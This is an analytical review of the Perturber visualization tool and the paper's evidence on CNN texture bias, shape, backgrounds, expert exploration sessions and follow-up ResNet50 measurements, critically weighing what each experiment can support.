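$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

At $p = 2$, nothing changes. At $p = 8$, a value of 0.6 rises to about 0.83, and at $p = 1024$ it is almost 1. Fine shading disappears while contours stay sharp. The adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy than the normally trained ones as $p$ rose.

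Perturber's shuffling scene repeats only part of this work. Zhang and Zhu compared normal networks with adversarially trained ones and did not test a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet. The scene reproduces the known result that the standard model tolerates shuffling. It also shows that the Stylized-ImageNet model is more sensitive to shuffling, which is a new but expected observation, based on only one dog.

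### Bare surfaces and silhouettes

Sietzen and colleagues then faded out the dog's texture. The Stylized-ImageNet model predicted a dog breed throughout, even when the surface was bare, while the standard model stopped classifying it as a dog, as in the "piggy bank" example.

In the last step, Sietzen and colleagues reduced the dog to a silhouette and rotated it. The standard model's predictions were unstable, especially when the dog faced the camera, which is the hardest view because the outline hides the profile of the muzzle and most of the body. The Stylized-ImageNet model reliably predicted "white wolf" with high probability. Its dog-related neurons in layer mixed4d responded to the front-facing silhouette, and they infer that the model had learned a more stable representation of a dog's head seen from the front.

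"White wolf" is an ImageNet class but not a dog breed, so the model was consistent but not quite right. A model that answered "white wolf" to almost any four-legged outline would look equally stable in this scene. Turning the cat's silhouette as well would help rule that out.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes. CNNs recognized far fewer of them than people did, and did worse still on drawings that kept only edges. But a silhouette differs from a training photograph in many ways at once, so a network may fail on it simply because it has never seen anything similar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore did not rely on these results for their argument, and designed the cue-conflict pictures to avoid this problem.

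The same objection applies to Perturber's bare dog and its silhouette. Training on paintings may have made the Stylized-ImageNet model more tolerant of unusual images in general, besides any effect on how it uses shape. The morphing grid is better evidence of texture bias because the images at its corners still show a fully textured animal.

### Frequencies, darkness and attacks

The supplement to the Perturber paper adds scenes on other known properties of CNNs, including one that uses high-pass filtering, which keeps only the fine detail. Perturber's frequency controls are based on a finding by Yin and colleagues (2019), who systematically studied how changes at different frequencies affect CNNs. Sietzen and colleagues summarize the finding by saying that high-frequency changes are a serious weakness of standard CNNs, while adversarially trained networks are weak against low-frequency changes.

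Zhang and Zhu had found a similar split by removing frequencies. With only the low frequencies of Caltech-256 photographs, the normal network still recognized 15.8% of the pictures it had classified correctly before, and an adversarially trained one recognized 71.1%. With only the high frequencies, the adversarially trained network did worse than the normal one. Someone who applies a high-pass filter in Perturber should therefore expect the adversarially trained model to fail first.

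The Stylized-ImageNet model has a different published weakness. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on stylized images made a network more robust to almost every distortion they tried, but more vulnerable to blur. They suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail, which teaches the network to depend on sharp edges. One expert looked for this weakness in Perturber but did not see it in the chosen scene.

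Another scene fades the picture to black by changing each colour value $c$ to $(1-\alpha)\,c$, where $\alpha$ is the slider setting. At $\alpha = 0.5$, neighbouring values of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.4 and 0.2, so the contrast between them halves. Earlier work that Sietzen and colleagues cite had found CNNs surprisingly robust to low contrast. A tool should reproduce published strengths like this as well as weaknesses, because if every slider broke the model, the fault might lie in the rendering. When Zhang and Zhu pushed pixel values towards middle grey, adversarial training gave no clear advantage, and all their networks deteriorated to a similar degree.

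The supplement also includes a targeted attack towards the class "Egyptian cat". Such attacks almost always succeed against an undefended network, so success against Perturber's standard model mainly confirms that the attack code works. In Zhang and Zhu's tests on Caltech-256, an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 reduced a normally trained network's accuracy from 83% to zero. The accuracy of a network trained against attacks of that size fell from 66% to 31%.

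The supplement's remaining scene follows neuron 222 through the saved checkpoints of adversarial fine-tuning, during which it stops responding and later responds again. No accuracy figure from an offline study can confirm this, so the scene is more an observation than a replay. The scene is also relevant to the assumption that a neuron keeps roughly the same role during fine-tuning. The neuron may have recovered its old role or acquired a similar one, and the activation map of a single scene can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, a user would need to test each checkpoint on many different inputs.

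### Choosing scenes with the answer in hand

Sietzen and colleagues asked whether someone could have discovered texture bias with Perturber. Their scenario doesn't settle this, because the published findings had already shaped the tool. Its separate shape and texture sliders follow Geirhos and colleagues, and its shuffling control follows Zhang and Zhu. A user who tries these sliders is repeating an experiment that someone else thought of. The difficult part of the original discovery was suspecting that shape and texture might affect a network's predictions separately, and Perturber's designers had already built that idea into the interface by 2021.

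The choice of neurons raises a similar problem. Sietzen and colleagues say they picked the mixed4b neuron by hand, but they don't report how many neurons or scenes they examined first. If only one in a hundred of Perturber's 5,808 neurons fit the texture account, they would have 58 to choose from. Hand-picking is a reasonable way to show readers what the display looks like, but it can't establish what is typical of the network.

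In a stricter test, researchers would choose the objects, viewpoints and neurons before anyone saw the predictions, and then report every result. To test whether a tool helps users discover weaknesses, they would need a model with a weakness that the users didn't know about and that no slider had been designed to reveal.

### The argument over texture bias

Recent studies have questioned the finding that the main scenario replays. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) first object to the cue-conflict pictures. Style transfer covers both the object and the background with the misleading texture, which gives that texture more area and may bias a CNN towards it. The transferred texture also carries colour and fragments of shape. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them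 towards shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about the background by showing that removing the texture around the object raised networks' shape-bias scores, although the shapes had not changed. This masking raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on stylized images did. Stylized training may therefore raise the score by making texture less distracting, without improving how the network uses shape.

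Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticize the score itself, because a ratio hides how often the network recognizes either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same 80% as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all their classes, the networks named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. When the researchers restricted the choice to preselected classes, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Texture leads in both cases, but the shape share calculated from these averages rises from 16% to 40%.

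Many of the pictures were also hard for people to read. In a study with 88 participants, Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict pictures and 0.29 for the textures. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) still measures shape bias with the original formula.

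Perturber's morphing grid avoids some of these faults. Its texture slider changes only the object, so cat fur doesn't spread over the background, and the model chooses from all 1,000 classes. The standard model's predictions still followed the fur, which is modest evidence that texture matters even without those artefacts. But the grid still mixes cues. The image wrapped around a 3D animal includes its colours, markings and the contrasts around its mouth, so swapping that image changes more than the fur.

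Burgert and colleagues used suppression instead of the conflict, weakening one kind of information and measuring how much accuracy remained. They tested the networks and 20 people, using 800 images in 16 categories. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
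| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |

They interpret the 3 × 3 shuffle as a loss of overall shape and the 6 × 6 shuffle as a loss of local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. Because the 6 × 6 shuffle did by far the most damage, they conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The gap between the two ResNet-50 networks suggests that training has a large influence, and Geirhos and colleagues had also attributed the texture bias to the training data rather than the architecture.

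The treatments differ in strength, which weakens the comparison between columns. By the measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their methods, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. This may explain some of the difference between 80% and 28%. They also acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial edges.

The shuffling results also show how little can be concluded from one scene. In Perturber's example, the network still recognized a dog after a 7 × 7 shuffle, while the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy at 6 × 6. The networks differ, and so do the standards for a correct answer. Burgert and colleagues required the right category to receive more than half the total probability, whereas Sietzen and colleagues accepted any dog breed as the top prediction. Still, someone who had seen only the dog example would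 probably overestimate how well CNNs classify shuffled pictures.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture packed with bottles counts as bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as shape. A 32-pixel square containing a piece of a dog's muzzle could support either account. Both sets of results fit the narrower claim that these CNNs depend more on local detail than on overall arrangement.

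A replay can still confirm what the model did when the original explanation is contested. The standard model did switch to a cat breed when the fur changed, whatever the reason. But a replay supports the explanation less if it shares the original's faults. Perturber's morphing grid creates its conflict without style transfer, so its agreement with Geirhos and colleagues gives their explanation some support. Its shuffling scene cuts up the picture as Zhang and Zhu did, so any artefact of the cutting would affect both. The neuron in that scene responded most strongly to contrasts around the mouth, which Burgert and colleagues could reasonably call local shape, so it fits the newer account at least as well as the old one.

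## What five experts found in live sessions

Sietzen and colleagues tested whether Perturber could also reveal weaknesses that its users did not already know about. They had five machine-learning researchers, four PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher, explore with it. The researchers worked on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and on designing robust models.

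Participants had no set task and chose their own scenes and perturbations. No second group explored the same networks with a different tool. The sessions therefore produced observations about Perturber's built-in networks and opinions about the tool, but did not measure how much the tool helped.

### How a session ran

Four of the five took part by video call, one at a time, for about an hour each. The fifth preferred to work alone and sent a written report.

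Each call began with the participant describing their research. The hosts, Stefan Sietzen and his thesis supervisor Manuela Waldner, then briefly demonstrated Perturber and asked for the participant's first impression and what they expected to learn. Next, the participant shared their screen and tried whatever they liked while thinking aloud. The hosts helped if the participant couldn't find a function. They finished by asking for an overall impression, likely benefits and suggestions. They recorded and transcribed every call, using speech recognition for some of the transcripts.

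Before each action, the hosts also asked participants what they intended to do and whether they expected a particular response from the network. Recording the answers made the sessions more informative than a casual trial, because people who see a strange prediction can easily believe afterwards that they had suspected it all along, and they tend to forget expectations that turned out wrong.

The paper describes some expectations that held and one that failed, but gives no totals, so readers can't tell how often the participants were right. Nobody watched the participant who reported in writing, so we have only that participant's account of whether the expectations came before the observations.

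### Participants with a stake in the tool

Two of the five participants had helped design Perturber and are co-authors on the paper. The other three had not used it before their sessions, but one of them later joined the design work and also became a co-author.

The remaining two experts were Robert Geirhos and Roland Zimmermann, who are thanked in the paper's acknowledgements. Geirhos led the study of texture bias described earlier, so one of the models on the screen had been trained on a dataset he helped create. Two of the paper's five authors hosted the calls, so the co-authors who took part must have been Mathias Lechner, Judy Borowski and Ramin Hasani. Sietzen's thesis summary credits Lechner and Hasani with helping to supervise the thesis, so two people who helped guide the project also supplied some of its evidence.

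These connections matter more for some kinds of evidence than for others. Anyone who sets the same sliders should see the same prediction, whether or not they helped build the tool. Praise for the tool is less reliable, since collaborators tend to be generous about a shared project and even a stranger may hold back criticism while its makers are listening. The participants' choice of what to try falls between the two in reliability, because people who had discussed the requirements for months probably knew which sliders were likely to produce something interesting.

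### What they saw

One participant described the aim as finding out how to break a model, and most of the exploration followed that pattern. Participants looked for a change that should not matter and watched for an unexpected response. The main observations in the paper's account are these:

| Observation | Reported by | How it compared with expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming or rotating disturbs the adversarially trained model | Three participants | Surprise |
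| Changing the background disturbs the adversarially trained model | Two | New discovery |
| Adversarial attacks affect only the standard model | One | Confirmation |
| An attack towards "badger" excites animal-related neurons in the standard model | One | Seen while confirming the above |
| The Stylized-ImageNet model is no more sensitive to blur than the standard model | One | Failed expectation |
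| Moving the dog sideways makes the standard model's label change rapidly | One | Demonstration for non-experts |
| Tilting the dog in front of a street disturbs the adversarially trained model | One | Demonstration for non-experts |

Participants explored freely, so a count of two means only that two people reported the effect. Perhaps only those two changed the background and both saw it, or perhaps all five changed it and three noticed nothing unusual. The first case would suggest that the weakness is much more obvious than the second would.

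The three reports are also not independent tests of the model, because the participants used the same saved network and probably the same few built-in objects. If the adversarially trained model has trouble with this particular dog, all three participants could have seen the same quirk.

### Rotation and unusual backgrounds

Most of the surprises involved the adversarially trained model. Three participants were surprised that it appeared vulnerable to zooming and turning, even though its training does not cover either.

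In one demonstration, the participant rotated the dog around the z-axis, which runs from the viewer into the picture, and put a street behind it. A large enough rotation around this axis turns the dog upside down. Together, these changes were enough to disturb the adversarially trained model.

This does not show whether either change alone would have caused the failure. The tilt might have, since dogs in ImageNet are mostly photographed upright, and so might the street. Or the model might cope with each change but not with both. To find out, a user would need four views: the original, the tilted dog on the original background, the upright dog on the street, and the tilted dog on the street. Making them with sliders takes less than a minute, but the paper reports only the last view.

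The race car is the best-documented example of a background effect. Blurring the background had little influence on the standard model's predictions. Sietzen and colleagues describe the adversarially trained model as very sensitive to the background, and report that it gave the class "racer" a probability of 11% when the car was in front of grass and 7% when it was in front of a uniform green.

The backgrounds are well chosen because a uniform green keeps roughly the colour of grass but removes the blades, so any difference between the two comes mostly from the detail in the grass. But the percentages are less striking than the description. At 11%, the odds in favour of "racer" are about 1 to 8, and at 7% they are about 1 to 13, so the change in background divides the odds by about 1.6. The same change in odds would lower a confident prediction of 90% to about 85%, and few people would call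 that very sensitive.

More notably, the model gave "racer" a low probability in front of either background. The backgrounds could be the cause, if the car would score much higher on a racetrack. Or the model may give this rendered car a low probability against any background. The second explanation is worth checking because Perturber's adversarially trained model had a high error rate on its own training images. A user could try the car on a dozen backgrounds and compare how much each model's "racer" logit changes.

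### Sliding the dog across the frame

The standard model had its own weakness. One participant showed that its predictions sometimes changed rapidly while the dog simply moved across the picture.

This can happen because Inception-V1 shrinks its activation maps as it goes, partly by keeping a value only for every second position. A CNN applies the same filters at every position, so without this shrinking, their responses should move with the dog. Suppose a row of activations reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the next layer takes the first, third and fifth values. It receives 0, 0, 0, but if the pattern moves by one pixel, it receives 1, 1, 1. Real networks soften this effect, for example by taking the largest value in a small neighbourhood, but they don't remove it entirely.

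The sideways movement in Perturber may have had other effects too, because it covers a different part of the background and can push the dog's tail or nose out of the frame. The participant used the scene to illustrate how easily CNNs go wrong, and it is a good illustration whatever caused the error.

The participants who searched for failures also thought these scenes could give people outside the field a sense of how fragile image classifiers are. One suggested showing the tilted dog to "people fearing that AI will take over the world". A scene chosen because it fools a model is a vivid example, but it doesn't show how often the model fails on ordinary photographs.

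### Morphing without a correct answer

Participants particularly liked the live display for morphing, where viewers have to judge whether an answer is wrong because they can't check it against a stored label.

That judgement is quick, but it is hard to compare between people because it depends on when each person sees the animal change. Suppose the model switches to a cat breed at 40% on the morphing slider. A participant who already sees a cat at 35% would say the model switched too late, while one who still sees a dog at 60% would say it switched too early. This disagreement would only become visible if two people watched the same sequence, but the participants worked individually.

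Sietzen and colleagues list morphing, camera or object movements, new backgrounds, and combinations of movement and background among the changes that led to the most interesting observations. They don't list colour changes, frequency filters or adversarial attacks. This doesn't mean that the models withstood them, since in an hour people will mostly use the controls that give quick results. Turning a dog is easy to think of and gets an instant response, while an attack is slow to start and a frequency filter requires some idea of what to expect.

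### The attack towards "badger"

One participant used Perturber to confirm that adversarial training works as intended. Starting with the fire engine, he computed a targeted attack that pushed the model towards the class "badger". As he increased the attack's strength, some neurons in the standard model that normally respond to animals became more active, including two cat-related neurons in layer mixed4b. Their counterparts in the adversarially trained model hardly changed.

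Several layers before the output, the standard model began to respond as if the picture also contained parts of an animal, although a person would still see only a fire engine. This matched the change in the model's output. An attack could in principle work just by weakening everything that suggests a fire engine, leaving another class with the highest score.

Two neurons are a small sample, though, and the attack might also have activated many unrelated neurons. A simple control would be to repeat the attack with a target such as "teapot". If the cat-related neurons showed little activity, their response to the "badger" attack would probably reflect the target. If they became just as active, they might respond to almost any computed noise.

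The participant concluded that adversarial attacks affect only the standard model, but the reported probabilities do not quite support this. After the attack, the probability of "fire engine" dropped to 0.1% in the standard model and to 6% in the adversarially trained one. So the adversarially trained model's prediction changed too, even though the two displayed neurons hardly reacted.

The paper does not state the starting value, so the size of the change is unclear. A fall from 60% to 6% would be a serious failure, but a fall from 8% would be minor. A low starting value is quite possible, since the model gave the race car in front of grass 11%. It would also help to know which of the two models the attack targeted.

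### The blur that made no difference

The clearest failed prediction came from a participant who expected the Stylized-ImageNet model to be noticeably more vulnerable to blur than the standard model. The prediction was reasonable, since Geirhos and colleagues had measured this weakness in a network trained on stylized images. But when the participant blurred the scene, the Stylized-ImageNet model was no more sensitive than the standard one.

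The published result and the observation can both be correct, because Geirhos and colleagues measured average accuracy over a large set of photographs, and many individual photographs can differ from the average. If blur hurt the Stylized-ImageNet model more than the standard model in 70 scenes out of 100, a person who picked one of the 100 at random would have a 30% chance of seeing no such disadvantage.

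An easy scene can also hide a difference between models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blurring lowers the dog class's lead over its nearest rival by 1 logit in the standard model and by 2 in the Stylized-ImageNet model. If both models start with a lead of 4, both will still predict "dog", and someone watching the top label will see no difference. On a harder image, where both start with a lead of 1.5, only the Stylized-ImageNet model will fail. A test over many images includes such borderline cases, but a clearly visible dog in the middle of the frame is not one of them.

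The networks also differed. Geirhos and colleagues trained a different architecture, while Perturber's Stylized-ImageNet model began as a copy of the standard model and may have kept some of that model's tolerance for blur. A rendered object may also have less fine detail than a photograph, so blur would remove less. The session can't separate these explanations, and a single scene is weak evidence against the published finding.

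The same reasoning applies to the successful observations. The tilted dog and the race car were also single scenes, so the participants who saw them had no more evidence than the one who blurred the picture. Measurements on other images are needed before treating a surprising failure as a discovery or dismissing a surprising success as bad luck with the scene.

In the blur case, the participant stated an expectation that had support in the literature, and the result in Perturber contradicted it. Sietzen and colleagues published that result, which suggests that they did not report only the scenes that made Perturber look accurate.

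### Predictions first, neurons second

Participants mostly watched the list of predictions, which they found instant, useful and easy to interpret. Most of their insights came from changes in this list. They used the neuron displays much less, and the main example of a participant using them is the "badger" attack.

Perturber's designers had considered a view of the hidden layers essential for understanding why a model fails. The sessions don't refute this, because the participants were mainly trying to find out whether the model fails, and for that they needed only its output. In an hour-long session, most people would probably rather try another background than search for a responsive neuron.

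Because the participants relied on predictions, Sietzen and colleagues suggest using live perturbation on black-box models, which reveal only their outputs. They still think neuron activations are essential for understanding which features influence a decision, but they base this view on their own texture and shape scenario, in which they chose the neurons themselves.

Participants used the feature visualizations mainly to describe differences between the models. They called the adversarially trained model's visualizations more "intuitive" or "cartoonish" than the standard model's. That impression could mislead, because recognizable visualizations don't guarantee that a model's predictions will hold when the image changes. A picture that resembles a dog's head suggests that the network recognizes dogs much as people do, but participants had disrupted this same network's predictions with a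 tilt and a street background.

One participant sometimes found the visualizations hard to interpret, and the paper records a recommendation to show natural images as well. The tool would run a collection $D$ of photographs through the network and display those that excite unit $k$ most strongly:

$$x^{*}_{D} = \arg\max_{x \in D} a_k(x)$$

This method differs from feature visualization only in searching real photographs instead of all possible images. The designers could compute these results beforehand, as they did the feature visualizations. Photographs are easier to recognize than synthetic patterns, but they can also be ambiguous. If the top nine all show dogs on lawns, the unit might respond to dogs, grass or the combination. Showing both kinds of picture would help, because the synthetic image may contain a dog's snout without the lawn.

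The sessions also show why Sietzen and colleagues want to add guidance towards potentially harmful changes. Participants kept returning to a few familiar controls, so they could easily have missed a weakness that depended on an unusual combination of lighting and colour.

### How an observation changes in the retelling

The records of these sessions differ in some details. One small difference is that Sietzen's thesis summary describes every session as an online meeting of about an hour, but according to the paper, one participant sent a report instead. A reader of the summary would think the researchers had watched all five people at work.

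The accounts of the two main observations differ in ways that matter more.

| | The paper's account of the sessions | The paper's reason for a follow-up test | The thesis summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | The adversarially trained model seems surprisingly vulnerable to some changes, such as zooming or rotating | The model is more sensitive than the standard model to geometric changes | Adversarially trained models are more sensitive to rotation of the main object around its vertical axis |
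| Background | The model is highly sensitive to changes in the background | The model is sensitive to changes in the background | Adversarially trained models depend more on backgrounds for their predictions |

The first row turns a finding that a model is vulnerable into a comparison with the standard model. These claims are different, because a model can fail when a dog turns and still do better than a standard model that fails sooner. The participants had both models side by side and may well have compared them, but the paper's description of their surprise doesn't include a comparison.

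The two accounts also differ on the kind of rotation. The only rotation the paper describes specifically is a tilt around the z-axis, in front of the street. In the thesis summary, the participants' hypothesis is about rotation around the vertical axis. The participants often rotated objects, so some of them probably tried both, but it is unclear which rotation surprised the three who reported being surprised.

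The participants observed that predictions changed with the background, which the second row describes as dependence on the background. "Dependence" implies that the model uses the background as evidence for the class, but the observation is also consistent with a busy background making the object harder to pick out.

Finally, both rows go from one saved network to adversarially trained models in general. Some of this sharpening is useful, because researchers can't measure "some geometric changes" until they decide which ones. But the sharpened hypotheses are then partly the researchers' own. Sietzen's summary says that quantitative experiments confirmed two hypotheses generated by the participants. It would be safer to say that the experiments tested two hypotheses suggested by the participants' remarks.

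The summary also lists three measured hypotheses among the project's contributions. The third appears to be Sietzen's training recipe, which came from general work with the tool rather than from the five sessions.

Such drift is hard to avoid in notes of live sessions. A participant may say "that's odd" while moving two sliders at once, and someone must later decide which model, change and comparison the remark was about. A speech transcript does not contain the slider settings. Perturber could solve much of this by saving the settings, the selected models and the predictions at every step. Other researchers could then reload a scene and check the claim, though they might not be able to reproduce the shuffled images unless the tool also saved the arrangement of the squares.

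### What the sessions can support

Sietzen and colleagues conclude from their case studies that Perturber helps users generate hypotheses quickly. Experts did form specific, testable hypotheses with it in about an hour. It is less clear that this was because of the tool, since these experts study robustness professionally and might have produced equally good ideas in the same time with a folder of photographs and an image editor.

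Comparing two groups of experts would have answered this. One group would use Perturber, and the other would study the same networks in an ordinary programming environment with the same time limit. Researchers would then test every hypothesis from both groups on new images and count how many held up. That count would matter more than the total number of hypotheses, since a fast tool can also help people produce wrong ideas faster. Such a study would be difficult because so few suitable experts are available, but even ten people could give a rough indication.

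The hosts' presence limits the evidence in other ways. They decided which features to demonstrate, and people are more likely to try what they have just seen. They also helped when participants got lost, so the sessions can't show how well someone would manage alone. The participant who wrote a report worked without the hosts, but the paper doesn't report that person's experience separately.

Small, closely connected groups of experts are common in this field. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined 52 papers on visualization tools for machine learning, including Perturber's, selected from 76 that offered an interactive tool, stated design goals and included some form of evaluation. In about three-quarters of the 52, the researchers worked directly with experts to establish what a tool should do, and in three the authors themselves served as experts. Many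 papers relied on the same small group for both development and evaluation. Subramonyam and Hullman warn that people outside such a group may not get the same benefits.

They also found that very few papers reported their study procedures in detail. The Perturber paper is fairly open by comparison. It discloses that some participants were co-authors, describes the order of each session and gives the participants' career stages. These details give readers reasons to discount the praise.

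Of the 52 papers in the survey, 27 described at least one action that someone had taken based on an insight, such as correcting training labels or changing a network's layers, but only 15 described one taken by an expert user. Nineteen reported the effect of an action on the model or its development. Both researchers read the first five papers but divided the rest between them, so these counts depend somewhat on individual judgement. The account of the Perturber sessions doesn't mention any participant repairing or retraining a model as a result, but they had little reason to, since the tool supplied the networks they worked with.

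Sietzen and colleagues defend including co-authors among the participants by noting that collaborators often become co-authors in design studies, where visualization researchers build a tool with the specialists who will use it. That is a fair description, and specialists who spend months on a tool deserve credit and understand its purpose better than a stranger would. But the practice can still bias an evaluation. The opinions of the two participants who did not become authors are stronger evidence of whether the tool is useful, even though they too knew that its makers were listening.

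The stronger defence of the sessions is that their purpose was to generate hypotheses. Participants valued Perturber as a way to form hypotheses for formal testing in a more controlled setting, and Sietzen and colleagues went on to measure two of the observations on another network. It does little harm if a hypothesis comes from a co-author, a hint by the host or a single unusual image of a dog, provided that the test uses different images and could have contradicted the hypothesis.

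## Measurements that test what the experts saw

After the sessions, Sietzen and colleagues took measurements to test two of the participants' observations, that the adversarially trained model was sensitive to new backgrounds and to geometric changes such as rotation. Neither observation could be tested as stated, because the participants had not specified the exact change, the model for comparison, or how much the output would have to change to count as bad.

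The researchers first turned each remark into a testable claim that the adversarially trained model does worse than the standard one. They then chose a new pair of networks and a score, and ran both networks on the same set of images.

The new networks were two versions of ResNet50, a deeper CNN with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. The standard version came from torchvision, a widely used collection of trained image models, and the adversarially trained version came from the robustness library, written by students in Aleksander Mądry's laboratory. Weaknesses caused by adversarial training itself should also appear in ResNet50, while quirks of Perturber's fine-tuned Inception-V1 probably would not.

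Because the tests used a different network, though, a negative result would have left it unclear whether the participants had misjudged what they saw or had seen something true only of Inception-V1. Running the same tests on Perturber's own two models would have settled this, but the paper reports results only for ResNet50.

### Nine classes and borrowed backgrounds

Sietzen and colleagues examined the role of backgrounds with an existing test, the Background Challenge. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test to separate a classifier's use of an object from its use of the scene behind it.

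The researchers grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. From each they took 450 test photographs in which ImageNet's annotators had drawn a box around a single object. The GrabCut algorithm traced the object inside the box, and the researchers checked the test images by hand and discarded bad cut-outs. To get a background without its object, they removed the whole box and filled the hole with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the photograph. They avoided neural networks that generate the missing part, because such a network might fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

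After separating the objects from their backgrounds, they could recombine the two. In one set of images, each object appears on a background from another photograph of the same class. In another, the background comes from a randomly chosen class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two sets. The table shows it for three networks trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way.

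| Test images | MobileNet-v3s | EfficientNet-b0 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 67.9% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| Nine classes, unaltered | 91.0% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Background of the same class | 69.7% | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Background of a random class | 56.1% | 67.8% | 76.3% |
| Background gap (points) | 13.6 | 11.9 | 6.0 |
| Background alone | 15.7% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

ResNet-50 loses about 14 points when its objects move to another background of the same class. The new background still suggests the right class, so most of this loss probably comes from rough edges and other traces of cutting and pasting. Someone who compared unaltered photographs with random backgrounds would attribute the full 20-point loss to the background, but the gap between same-class and random backgrounds is only six points.

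Random backgrounds measure the average case. Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst case by searching for backgrounds that make a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. They found one for 87.5% of the objects. Some backgrounds worked on many objects, and the most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. The attacker only chooses among backgrounds from real photographs and adds no computed noise.

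### 12.3% against 22.3%

On the Background Challenge, Sietzen and colleagues report 22.3% accuracy for the standard ResNet50 and 12.3% for the adversarially trained one, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. They conclude that the adversarially trained network is considerably more susceptible to adversarial backgrounds.

The ten-point difference is in the same direction as what the two participants saw on one rendered car, and it was measured on photographs of many objects. If the challenge uses all 4,050 test objects, sampling variation can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

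How close 12.3% is to guessing depends on how the test was scored, which Sietzen and colleagues don't say. If the network saw each object once, a guesser would be right one time in nine, or about 11%, so the adversarially trained network was practically guessing. But a worst-case test may count an object as recognized only if the network gets it right on every background tried. A guesser would then have a chance of 1 in 81, or 1.2%, with just two backgrounds, and almost none with a hundred. In that case, the network recognized about one object in eight on every background, which is poor but well above chance.

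The challenge is also a harder test than the one the participants ran, because it uses the most damaging backgrounds. The participants swapped a street for a lawn or blurred the grass without searching for the worst case, so testing on random backgrounds would have been closer to what they did. The two tests can give very different results for the same architecture. ResNet-50 gets 76.3% accuracy on random backgrounds in Xiao and colleagues' table and 22.3% on the challenge.

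### Which network took the test

An adversarially trained network may also score lower because it is worse at recognizing objects on any background. To check this, one must know which network was used and how accurate it is on ordinary images. The paper says the network was trained against attacks with an L2 size of 3/255, but that figure is probably a misprint.

*Robustness (Python Library)* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) lists the ResNet50 networks that come with the library. The L2 network was trained against attacks of size 3.0. Only the L-infinity networks have sizes divided by 255, at 4/255 and 8/255. The library's documentation, MadryLab's *robustness package*, also writes an L2 size as a plain number, 0.5 in its example. Sietzen and colleagues therefore most likely used the 3.0 network and added the "/255" from the L-infinity sizes.

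The two sizes differ by a factor of 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours holds 150,528 numbers. Spread evenly over all of them, an L2 change of 3.0 moves each number by

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0077$$

which is about two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. An L2 change of 3/255 would move each number by less than a hundredth of one step. Training against attacks that small would probably leave a network much as it was, and its poor score on backgrounds would then be hard to explain.

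Madry Lab's later collection, *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), includes a network trained at an L2 perturbation size of 0.01, close to 3/255. But Sietzen and colleagues cite the lab's earlier library, which lists no ResNet50 trained at such a small size.

### Weak recognition or distracting backgrounds

The table below lists the known figures for the pair, assuming the 3.0 network. The first and last rows come from Engstrom and colleagues, and the middle row from Sietzen and colleagues.

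| Test | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.1% | 57.9% |
| Background Challenge | 22.3% | 12.3% |
| L2 attack of size 3.0 | 0.1% | 35.2% |

The training worked, since the robustly trained network still classifies more than a third of the photographs correctly under the attack that destroys the standard network's accuracy. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 18 points. Some loss of this kind is usual, and in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues also describe robust ImageNet models as less accurate than standard ones.

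A network that generally recognizes fewer objects will also recognize fewer on hostile backgrounds, even if the backgrounds distract it no more than they distract another network. Dividing each network's challenge score by its accuracy on ordinary photographs gives a rough check. The result is 0.29 for the standard network and 0.21 for the adversarially trained one, so a difference remains. The check is rough because the ordinary photographs require a choice among 1,000 classes and the challenge among only nine, so mistaking one terrier for another lowers only the accuracy on ordinary photographs. On the nine classes, the two networks' accuracies may be much closer than 76% and 58%, in which case weak recognition explains less of the difference than it seems to.

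In Xiao and colleagues' results, more accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds, so some of the adversarially trained network's trouble might come with low accuracy, whatever its cause. MobileNet-v3s, which was not adversarially trained, is about ten points less accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-50 and has a background gap more than twice as large. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the gap, however, since EfficientNet-b0 almost matches ResNet-50 on ImageNet and still has twice its gap.

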